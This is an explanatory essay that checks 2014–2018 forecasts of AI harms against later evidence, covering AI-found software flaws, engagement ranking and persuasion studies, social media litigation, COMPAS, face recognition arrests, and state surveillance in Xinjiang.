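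By the autumn of 2026, large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, patched more than a thousand in one month. Attackers can no longer use a fixed flaw against an updated machine, so in the long run these fixes could leave software much safer than it was in 2018.

In the short run, finding flaws is easier than fixing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that VulnCheck had examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws its AI had found, and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. A fix also protects nobody until users install it. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) urged organisations to prepare for a flood of patches addressing decades of neglected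 problems.

Dave Chismon, a senior official at the agency, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. He quoted the security researcher Halvar Flake, who thinks attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political. An attacker loses little if an AI agent makes a mistake, but a hospital could lose access to patient records if an agent misconfigures its network. The hospital will therefore want people to approve each change, and they work more slowly than the attacker's software.

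The NCSC finds that today's automated tools make so much noise on a network that defenders can easily notice them, an advantage the 2018 paper did not expect. The paper predicted that AI attacks would be hard to trace, but noticing an attack is different from identifying the attacker. The NCSC also warns that later tools may be quieter.

### Verdicts on hacking and phishing

| Forecast | Horizon | Timing | Form |
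|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues: automated, tailored phishing | February 2023 | On time as an ability | Right about cost and quality; email fraud losses had barely risen by 2024 |
| Brundage and colleagues: AI finds software flaws | February 2023 | Late for serious flaws in widely used software; on time on the ten-year reading | Right that both sides would use it |
| Brundage and colleagues: AI carries out intrusions | February 2023 | Late by more than two years; on time on the ten-year reading | Right about speed and scale; the attacks are easier to notice than expected |
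| Cylance's poll: hackers use AI | Summer 2018 | Cannot be scored | Not scored, since it describes no particular attack |

The verdict on phishing is the least certain of the four. The ZeroFox experiment had shown by 2016 that software could tailor short messages, and ChatGPT could write a convincing full-length email before the forecast period ended. But the first test in which AI did both the research and the writing, and performed as well as experts, came in 2024. If the forecast required both, it came true late.

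The imagined ransomware epidemic has not happened. If 20 million people had each paid €300, criminals would have collected €6 billion. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware payments worldwide were about $800 million in 2024. The paper also predicted that large companies and governments would protect themselves first, leaving small firms and individuals exposed. The known victims of 2025 and 2026 include many large organisations, though this may partly reflect who has to report a breach. The Japanese regulator's table, for example, doesn't include families who lose their photographs to an automated attack.

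A later forecast did better on timing. In 2025 the NCSC predicted that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws and increase the number of attacks on systems without the latest fixes. British officials use that phrase for a probability of at least 95%. By the agency's own account in late 2026, the prediction has come true, which gives it a Brier score below 0.01. This was a much easier prediction to make than the 2018 forecast, because it covered two years instead of five and criminals were already using the technology.

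## Attention capture and targeted persuasion

Unlike the forecasters of AI hacking, those who wrote about attention and persuasion mostly described what they believed was already happening. Their timing is therefore hardly in question, and they should be judged on whether they were right about the cause and size of the harm.

They often ran three claims together:

- **Overuse:** ranking algorithms tuned to hold attention make people use platforms more than they want to.
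- **Extremism:** the same algorithms push people towards extreme or one-sided material.
- **Targeted persuasion:** campaigns can change votes by profiling people and tailoring messages to them.

Each can be true without the others. Someone can lose three hours a day to cookery videos without becoming an extremist.

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, made the best-known argument about overuse in a 2016 essay. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Eli Pariser had argued that personalised search results and feeds would show people only what they already agreed with. In 2017 and 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci went further, arguing that YouTube's recommendations led people to extremes. Brundage and colleagues imagined personalised messages sent to individuals in swing districts to influence their votes.

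In 2015, the World Economic Forum listed echo chambers, polarisation and opaque news algorithms among the drawbacks of having an online presence. It listed addiction as a drawback of implanted phones, smart glasses and internet-connected clothes. It put targeted news among the effects that might be good or bad.

### How engagement ranking works

A social network usually has far more posts to show a user than the user has time to read. Its software collects a few thousand candidates, predicts how likely the user is to react to each one in various ways, and adds up the predictions:

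score = Σ wₐ × P(a)

Here P(a) is the predicted probability of an action, such as a like or a reply, and wₐ is the weight the company gives that action. The highest-scoring posts appear first. Whatever the user does next becomes training data for later predictions.

In 2023 Twitter, now X, published some of its ranking weights, including 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. The photo scores 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 13.5 ≈ 0.12. An irritating political post that the user has a 2% chance of liking and a 3% chance of replying to scores 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 13.5 ≈ 0.42, so it appears first, even if nobody at the company wants people to argue.

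Smitha Milli and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice. In February 2023, they compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose for about 800 users with the posts those users would have seen in chronological order. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. The users did not prefer the algorithm's political posts to the chronological ones.

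### Using platforms more than people want to

Harris compared a phone to a slot machine, as B&T's *Ex-Googler Attacks Tech World For Hijacking People’s Minds* reported. People keep checking because they don't know whether they will find something good. In a PBS interview, he pointed to the two or three seconds Twitter took to show a user's notification count, which he thought built anticipation. A slow connection would cause the same delay, so the example is weaker than the general point.

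Unpredictable rewards, notifications and endless scrolling don't require AI, so isolating the effect of the ranking means changing only the ranking. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did this with a group of academics around the 2020 US election. For three months, they gave some consenting users a chronological feed and left others with the usual one. The Facebook experiment included about 23,000 people and the Instagram one about 21,000. Users with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram, and some of them moved to other apps.

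Ranking therefore increases use, but people might be glad of that. In 2020 the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone owners to try to measure how much of their use people regret. They paid some to cut their use and gave others a tool for setting daily limits. People with the tool used the apps about 16% less, although nobody paid them to set a limit and they could have ignored it. Those paid to cut back kept using their phones less after the payments stopped, which suggests that part of the earlier use was habit. The economists estimated from these results that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on their model of how habits form and covers every cause of overuse, including notifications and endless scrolling.

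An earlier experiment tested whether people were better off without Facebook. Before the 2018 midterms, Allcott and three colleagues paid a randomly chosen group $102 each to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Deactivation freed about an hour a day and raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. After the four weeks, the group used Facebook about 12 minutes a day less than the control group. A larger version in 2020, with about 35,000 users of Facebook and Instagram, found somewhat smaller gains in mood.

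These benefits are modest, but the typical participant in 2018 wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for a month, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was mostly a trap. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found one way to reconcile the two in a study of American students, many of whom used TikTok partly because other students did. They wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed, but would have paid about $28 for everyone at their university to leave together.

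Estimates of how many people are addicted are much less useful. A review of surveys from 32 countries put the share between 5% and 25%, depending on how many symptoms the researchers required.

### Filter bubbles and the 2020 election experiments

Pariser was right that feeds lean towards people's own political side. In 2020 the median American Facebook user got about half of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, about 15% from the other side, and the rest from sources in between. Few people were completely cut off from the other side.

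As part of the same collaboration with Meta, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues then tested whether the tilt affects opinions. For three months they cut the like-minded content shown to randomly chosen users by about a third. These users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but their views did not measurably change on any of eight outcomes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. The sample of about 23,000 was large enough to rule out all but small effects. The chronological feed did not measurably change users' political attitudes either, though it showed them more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources.

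The experiments had several weaknesses, though many news reports took the results as clearing the algorithms. They lasted three months, a short time to change opinions that people formed over decades, and ran at the end of a campaign in which few voters were still undecided. They also changed only individual users' feeds. If engagement ranking rewards politicians and newspapers for being angrier, people with chronological feeds see the angrier material too, so comparing them with people who have ranked feeds can't detect this effect.

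Meta had also altered its usual algorithm. Around the election it introduced dozens of emergency measures against misinformation, and Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues calculated in 2024 that these cut the share of views going to untrustworthy news sources by about a quarter. Users were still assigned to groups at random, so the comparison was fair. But the "normal" feed showed less untrustworthy news than usual, so the study may understate the algorithm's effects in an ordinary year.

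Later experiments on X did find effects. In 2024 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to re-order the feeds of about 1,250 people for ten days, without the company's help. When the extension moved posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms down the feed, people's feelings about the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale, roughly as much as Americans' feelings had cooled in three years.

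Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 X users to a chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved to the right on several issues, such as the investigations of Donald Trump. People who switched in the opposite direction did not move back. While using the algorithm, they had started to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still saw after switching. This seriously limits what can be concluded from the 2020 experiments, which mostly took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years.

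### YouTube and radicalisation

Tufekci (2018), in *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, reported that after she watched Trump rallies on YouTube for an article in 2016, the site started to recommend white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She got similar results with other subjects and called the site "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called the exercise unscientific, but it described something many people had seen. Recommendations accounted for over 70% of viewing time on the site by August 2017, according to ArtsJournal's *The Radicalization Of YouTube (All To Sell Ads)*.

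Rebecca Lewis of the research institute Data & Society offered a different explanation. Her report, covered in CJR's *YouTube's secret life as an engine for right-wing radicalization* (2018), described right-wing pundits who deliberately drew viewers towards more extreme positions. In a later essay, excerpted in the Social Science Research Council's *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine*, she argued that critics paid too much attention to recommendations. If she is right, changing the algorithm would leave much of the problem in place, because viewers would still follow the people they like.

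To audit YouTube's recommendations, Muhammad Haroon and colleagues created more than 100,000 automated accounts, had them watch videos of a particular political leaning and recorded what YouTube recommended next. The longer an account followed the recommendations, the more often YouTube recommended problematic channels, such as those of conspiracy theorists, especially if the account leaned right. These channels never made up more than about 2.5% of recommendations, but more than a third of the accounts came across at least one.

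Other teams used records of what real people watched. Annie Chen and colleagues recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020. About 6% watched a video from an extremist channel, and most of that viewing came from a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. They usually subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. Viewers very rarely followed recommendations from ordinary videos to extremist ones. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people and had them follow only recommendations. The accounts given heavy partisan viewers' histories ended up with more moderate material than those viewers went on to choose themselves.

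The results of the two kinds of audit are consistent if YouTube recommends some extreme videos to people with extreme leanings, but few other people watch the ones they are offered. Even so, 2.5% of recommendations is a lot of videos on a site with billions of viewers, and a few people radicalised this way could do serious harm without appearing in a sample of 1,181.

The audits by Haroon and Chen can't show whether Tufekci was right about 2016, because they came after YouTube changed its recommendations. In January 2019 the company announced that it would recommend less "borderline" material, and it later said that Americans' viewing of such videos through recommendations had fallen by 70%. Tufekci's criticism may be one reason for the change. Hosseinmardi's earlier work covered 2016 to 2019, using the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans, and found little sign that recommendations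 were driving people to the far right. This is the best evidence against her for the period she was writing about, though browsing records don't show which videos YouTube recommended.

### Cambridge Analytica

The fear of targeted persuasion peaked in March 2018, when newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained the Facebook data of millions of people without their knowledge. About 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz that also collected data on their friends. Facebook put the total number of people affected at up to 87 million. Cambridge Analytica had worked for Trump's 2016 campaign and boasted that it could tailor messages to voters' personalities.

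The US government fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for privacy violations. A New Mexico jury found in September 2026 that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, including about its investigation of other app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. But nobody has shown that the profiles changed any votes. The UK's data protection regulator, which seized Cambridge Analytica's computers, concluded in 2020 that the company's methods were mostly standard and that some of the company's staff doubted they worked.

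The boasts had some scientific basis. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues showed that a person's Facebook likes could predict their politics and, less accurately, their personality. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues tested ads matched to personality. In their best-known experiment, women saw beauty ads written for either extraverts or introverts, and matched ads produced about 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. The ads reached 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people. A 50% increase in so low a rate is useful to a shop but wouldn't change many election results. Dean Eckles and colleagues pointed out that Facebook's software chose which users within each group saw the ads, so the groups may have differed in more than the wording they saw.

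Votes are harder to change than purchases. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. In 2020 academics working with Meta removed political ads from the feeds of tens of thousands of users for six weeks and found no detectable effect on their opinions, turnout or votes. The experiment removed both sides' ads, however, so each campaign's ads may have worked but cancelled out the other's.

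### What personalisation adds

To measure the value of tailoring, researchers have to compare a tailored message with a good general one. Ben Tappin and colleagues did this in 2023, using machine learning to pick the best policy ad for each kind of person. For one set of messages, this beat the alternatives by 70% or more, though the gain came mainly from one of the two issues they studied. Knowing more than one fact about a person added nothing measurable, so a campaign that knew only voters' party would have done about as well as one with a detailed profile.

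Language models made it possible to write a new message for every voter, as Brundage and colleagues had imagined. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested this in 2024 on about 8,600 people, using OpenAI's GPT-4. Its messages were persuasive, but those tailored to traits such as a reader's age, sex and politics worked no better than general ones.

A smaller study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) got a very different result. It had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81% higher than in debates between people. Without those facts, they were about 21% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Personalisation therefore seems to have raised the odds by about half (1.81 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 1.5), with a wide margin of error.

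The largest experiment so far supports the sceptics' view. In 2025 Hackenburg and different colleagues had about 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Conversations with a model changed opinions by several points on a 100-point scale, 40 to 50% more than reading a message it had written. Personalisation added less than half a point. Training a model specifically to persuade, or prompting it to fill its answers with facts, had a much larger effect, but also led it to make more false statements.

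Conversations with AI models can also affect how people expect to vote. In 2024, Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a model that argued for one of the presidential candidates. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris model moved about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the effects in Canada and Poland the next year were around ten points. These shifts are larger than those political advertising usually produces.

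Participants in such studies have agreed to take part, usually for money. Getting voters to listen would be harder. Suppose 250 changed votes would decide a district, and one in 50 of the opponent's supporters would change their vote after talking with a chatbot. A campaign would have to get 12,500 of those supporters to talk with it. No campaign is known to have done that by the end of 2026, though American campaigns were spending heavily on AI-generated advertisements by then.

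### Teenagers' mental health

Most of the later argument over social media has been about children. Depression and anxiety among American teenagers, especially girls, rose after about 2012, as smartphones spread. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that phones and social media were the main cause.

In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 British and American adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and his colleague Jean Twenge replied that the analysis combined social media with television and computer games, and girls with boys. They put the correlation for girls' use of social media alone at about 0.15 to 0.20, which would account for 2 to 4% of the variation.

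A correlation between social media use and unhappiness can't show which came first, since unhappy teenagers may spend more time online. Scientific American also notes evidence that young people who use social media in moderation score higher on well-being than those who don't use it, perhaps because teenagers with friends have more reason to go online.

Better evidence on cause comes from Facebook's early years, when it opened to one American university after another. Luca Braghieri and colleagues found that students' mental health got slightly worse, by 0.085 standard deviations, after Facebook arrived at their university. This supports Haidt's view that social media can be harmful, but Facebook had no ranked feed for most of that period, so the result isn't evidence that engagement ranking causes harm. The deactivation experiments recruited adults, so they didn't measure effects on younger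 girls. In the 2020 experiment, however, the benefit of leaving Instagram was largest for women aged 18 to 24, at about 0.11 standard deviations, which is a reason to worry about girls too.

### The trials of 2026

American courts began deciding cases about social media harms before scientists had agreed on them. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent for harming Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. It awarded her $6 million, 70% of it from Meta, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). US law generally protects companies from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers avoided that protection by suing over the platforms' design, including endless scrolling, autoplaying videos and constant notifications.

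The companies pointed to records of abuse at home, and to a therapist who had never noted social media as a factor. But the jury only had to decide whether the apps were a "substantial factor", not whether they were the main cause. Such a verdict settles what happened to one person, on the balance of the evidence, but is weak evidence about the average teenager. Some of Meta's critics were also uneasy about the verdict. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) called Meta a terrible company but warned against celebrating. It is hard to blame the design without also blaming the content, because endless scrolling holds nobody's attention unless there is something worth watching.

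The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and the companies appealed. The second Los Angeles plaintiff settled with Google, TikTok and Snap but dropped his claim against Meta without payment, according to the Daily Journal. In November Snap settled with two more plaintiffs during jury selection, so that trial never began (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

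The largest case ended in a settlement. Four states went to trial against Meta in Oakland on 18 August, the first of 29 to do so (Bansal (2026), in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). Eight days later Meta agreed to pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years, and the judge approved the deal. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives the terms for users under 18:

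- a limit of two hours a day, and no use between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent agrees
- no notifications at night or during school hours
- no counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- the option of a feed that isn't personalised

Only the last of these directly changes the ranking, and only for teenagers who choose it. The payments come to at most $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's revenue. Competitors' behaviour may matter more to Meta. The daily limit falls to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms. Meta has urged them to, arguing that teenagers restricted on one app move to another, which the 2020 experiments support.

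### National age limits

Australia banned under-16s from social media in December 2025. By October 2026, more than 60 countries were formally considering restrictions, but only seven had a ban in force (Perrino, 2026, *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*). The rules vary a good deal. Brazil requires platforms to link the accounts of under-16s to their parents' accounts (Hürriyet Daily News, *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*). A proposed EU law would ban under-13s and restrict under-15s.

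Social media bans for children have been hard to enforce. Perrino reports that more than 80% of Australians under 16 were still using social media accounts in the first few months of the ban there. Children had easier ways around it than a VPN, software that hides a user's location, so only 7% said they had used one. Some children elsewhere have fooled age checks by drawing on a moustache. Malaysia postponed its ban from June 2026 to January 2027 after companies declined to check identity documents.

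We can't yet learn much about mental health from the Australian ban because so many children are still on social media. If giving up social media improved a teenager's well-being by 0.1 standard deviations and one in five gave it up, the average would rise by 0.02, too little for most surveys to detect. A ban that everyone obeyed might do more than this calculation suggests, because it's easier to stay off an app when your friends aren't on it, as the students who wanted everyone to leave TikTok knew.

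### Verdicts on attention and persuasion

| Claim | Horizon | Timing | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement ranking makes people use platforms more than they want to | None | Already present | Right about the cause; ranking explains only part of the overuse |
| Personalised feeds trap people in filter bubbles | None | Already present, as a tilt | Overstated; most people still see other views, and changing feeds has had small or no effects on opinion |
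| YouTube's recommendations radicalise viewers | None | Cannot be scored | Probably rare since 2019; the evidence for earlier years is thin but mostly against it |
| Brundage and colleagues: personalised messages change votes in swing districts | February 2023 | On time as an ability; no documented change in a result | Right that software could write the messages; tailoring adds little to their effect |

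Harris's forecasts were the most accurate, perhaps because he was describing products he had worked on. The conclusion about extremism is the least certain, since it depends heavily on experiments that began after people had been exposed to the algorithms for years. If Gauthier's result on X holds for other platforms, those experiments have underestimated the effect.

The Malicious Use report covered only intentional harm, which excluded the harm that ended up in court. It described a propagandist exploiting a platform's algorithm, whereas the lawsuits concerned the effects of the algorithm and the rest of the design in normal use, when companies wanted people to keep watching.

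## Biased decisions and state surveillance

Two of the harms that people warned about in 2014–2018 had already been documented during those years. By May 2016 journalists had found that a risk score used in American courts made different mistakes about black and white defendants. By June 2017 police in Xinjiang, a region of western China, were detaining people whom a data platform had flagged as suspicious. Writers on bias and surveillance therefore had evidence of harm, and mainly had to predict how far it would spread.

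### The COMPAS risk score

COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe, rates defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Broward County in Florida used it mostly to help decide whom to release before trial. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* checked the scores of 7,214 defendants against later arrest records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and any score above 4 as "higher risk".

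| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders with a low-risk score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of people with a higher-risk score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that the score was unbiased because it was about equally accurate for both races and a given rating indicated much the same likelihood of reoffending for each. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy judges but looked very different to defendants, particularly those wrongly classified as future criminals.

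Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that the two kinds of fairness conflict whenever the groups reoffend at different rates. Her formula is

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, v is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders the score misses. If v and m are the same for two groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ too.

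Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, the score flags 60% of reoffenders as high-risk, and 60% of the people it flags go on to reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 40 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 30 | 24 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 20 | 16 |
| All non-reoffenders | 50 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 27% |

Flagging only 13 of group A's non-reoffenders instead of 20 would lower the group's rate to about 27%. But then about 70% of group A's high-risk ratings would be right, against 60% of group B's, and a judge would have to read the same rating differently depending on the defendant's group. Only a score that made no errors, or equal rates of reoffending in the two groups, would remove the conflict.

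Which measure matters more depends on how the score is used. A false positive that keeps someone in jail does more harm than one that gets them a place on a support programme. Chouldechova also found that the racial gap in false positives persisted among people charged with minor offences who had similar records. She still opposed abandoning such tools, because statistical predictions of reoffending tend to be more accurate than professionals' judgement.

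The proof takes the rates of reoffending as given, but ProPublica's data recorded arrests, not crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from policing. A score could then predict arrests equally well for both races and still overstate black defendants' risk of reoffending.

ProPublica also made a data-processing mistake that left too many reoffenders in its sample. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the true two-year reoffending rate for all defendants at 36.2%, not 45.1%. The correction barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands. But it lowers the share of higher-risk ratings that were right, from 61% to about 52% if the error rates stay the same.

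COMPAS was also hardly advanced AI. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that people recruited online, with no legal training, predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, and so did a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions.

### What O'Neil and AI Now expected

In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, published in September 2016, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil argued that the most damaging scoring systems are secret, widespread and harmful to the people they misjudge. The *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) cited her warning about a "pernicious feedback loop" in policing. Officers record more crime where they patrol more, and software that learns from those records sends them back to the same streets.

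The evidence for this loop is weaker than the argument for it. A randomised trial in Los Angeles, published in 2018, found that predictive software made no significant difference to the racial mix of arrests, though some of the trial's authors had ties to the company that sold the software. The trial compared the software with human analysts who used the same crime records, so both may have been biased in the same way. Los Angeles stopped using the software in 2020.

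Organisers of the first AI Now symposium, in July 2016, wanted to influence decisions in the "next five to 10 years", according to NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium*. A generous scorer can therefore give their warnings until July 2026. Campolo and colleagues added more specific expectations the following year:

- Software that had learned old associations, such as "female" with "receptionist", might reinforce inequality if employers used it in hiring.
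- "Predictive privacy harms" would become a greater concern as software inferred intimate facts, such as drug abuse, from Facebook posts.
- A new data platform for US immigration agents would start work in late 2017.

Some forecasters urged courts, hospitals, schools and welfare agencies to stop using systems that outsiders could not inspect. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) said that governments were instead rapidly adopting automated decision-making. One example was Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. A nurse had assessed her as needing 56 hours of home care a week, but in 2016 the state switched to an algorithm, which cut her care to 32 hours.

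### Errors in face recognition

In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested three companies' software for telling men from women in photographs. The software misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test, all three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by at least 17 percentage points. Amazon's software, which the first test had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women.

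In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested how well Amazon's software identified people, a different task from guessing their sex. The test compared members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. Whittaker and colleagues gave the error rate as nearly 40% for non-white members and 5% for white ones. The first figure is impossible, because Congress had more than 100 non-white members and 40% of them would be more than 28. The ACLU had reported that nearly 40% of the *wrong matches* were of non-white members, which makes their error rate about 10%. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used a looser setting than the company recommended to police.

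The US standards agency NIST ran a much larger test in 2019, on 189 algorithms. Many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, but some of the most accurate showed little difference. The problem remained in 2025, when Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software police used to search custody photographs. At one setting, it produced false matches for 5.5% of black people, 4% of Asian people and 0.04% of white people.

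### Arrests after false matches

Even accurate software will produce false matches if the database is large enough. Whittaker and colleagues mention a sheriff's department that could search at least 300,000 mugshots. If software wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, each search of that database will return about three innocent people, whether or not the culprit is in it.

In January 2020, Detroit police held Robert Williams, a black man, for about 30 hours over stolen watches after a false facial recognition match. He was the first American known at the time to have been wrongfully arrested after such a match, but reporters later learned that New Jersey police had arrested Nijeer Parks on a false match in February 2019. In Williams's case, a security contractor had picked his photograph from a line-up, but she had seen the thief only on video. Such a check adds little,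 because the software has already selected someone who looks like the thief.

By June 2026 there had been "over a dozen" such arrests, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). That is a tiny share of the millions of arrests American police make each year, but the count is a minimum because suspects often never learn that police used the software. Nearly all the people arrested in the earliest known cases were black.

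Facial recognition mistakes have continued to lead to arrests. US marshals arrested a Tennessee grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting. She spent six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, had shown he was not at the bank when someone presented a forged cheque. According to his complaint, the police department's own policy allowed matches to serve only as leads. If so, the detective ignored an existing rule against this kind of arrest.

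### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits, mostly in the 2010s. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Officials did much of the damage, though people often blame an algorithm.

From 2013 a machine-learning model scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. For a time, one of the risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that this was unlawful discrimination. The officials also got no explanation of why an application had scored high.

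The model selected parents for checks, but the penalty came from how officials read the law. They read it as all-or-nothing, so parents who could not document a small part of their costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, often more than €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. Officials also refused many parents repayment plans by labelling them deliberate cheats. In one of the best-known episodes, a fraud team cut off about 300 families whom the model had not selected, because they used the same childminding agency.

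A fairer model would have spread the checks more evenly between Dutch and foreign parents, but the penalties would still have ruined families. Proportionate penalties would have left the model discriminatory, but a typical mistake might then have meant some paperwork and a few hundred euros for a family.

Whittaker and colleagues describe a US case in which officials were even more clearly responsible. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) altered its own risk-assessment software to recommend detention for every immigrant in custody.

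### Hiring software

In October 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had scrapped an experimental recruiting program that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The program had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men. Campolo and colleagues had warned of something similar a year earlier, but Amazon had already built the program by then.

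The largest court case concerns Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it without success. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let other applicants over 40 join his age-discrimination claim. The case was still open in 2026. In January 2026, applicants sued the company Eightfold, claiming it scored them in secret and gave them no chance to correct mistakes.

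Language models have shown bias in opposite directions in different experiments. In 2024 researchers at the University of Washington found that three models favoured CVs with white-sounding names in 85% of comparisons. A year later Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that several leading models, given realistic details about the employer, favoured black and female candidates. An employer therefore can't tell which candidates its software favours without testing it.

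### The flagged citizen and Xinjiang

Brundage and colleagues predicted that states would use automated surveillance to suppress dissent. They illustrated this with a fictional office worker, Avinash, who is angry about corruption. He rants online, then orders some smoke bombs and materials for a protest sign. The next day a police officer comes to his workplace because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him. When Avinash objects, the officer tells him he can't argue with 99.9% accuracy.

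Suppose that 100 people in a city of 10 million are planning violence, and a surveillance system correctly classifies 99.9% of them and 99.9% of everyone else. It will flag nearly all of the 100, but also about 10,000 people who are planning nothing, so only about 1% of the people it flags will be planning violence.

Police in Xinjiang were already using something like this system when the Malicious Use report came out in February 2018. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' visits to people's homes. Human Rights Watch described the platform that same month and reverse-engineered the police's phone app the next year. The app prompted officers to investigate people who used too much electricity, avoided the front door or rarely spoke to their neighbours. According to a leaked government document, the platform flagged 24,412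 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Police sent 15,683 of them to camps and held 706 more on criminal charges.

Whittaker and colleagues cited estimates that the camps held several hundred thousand to nearly a million people. China says they were centres for vocational training and preventing extremism. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

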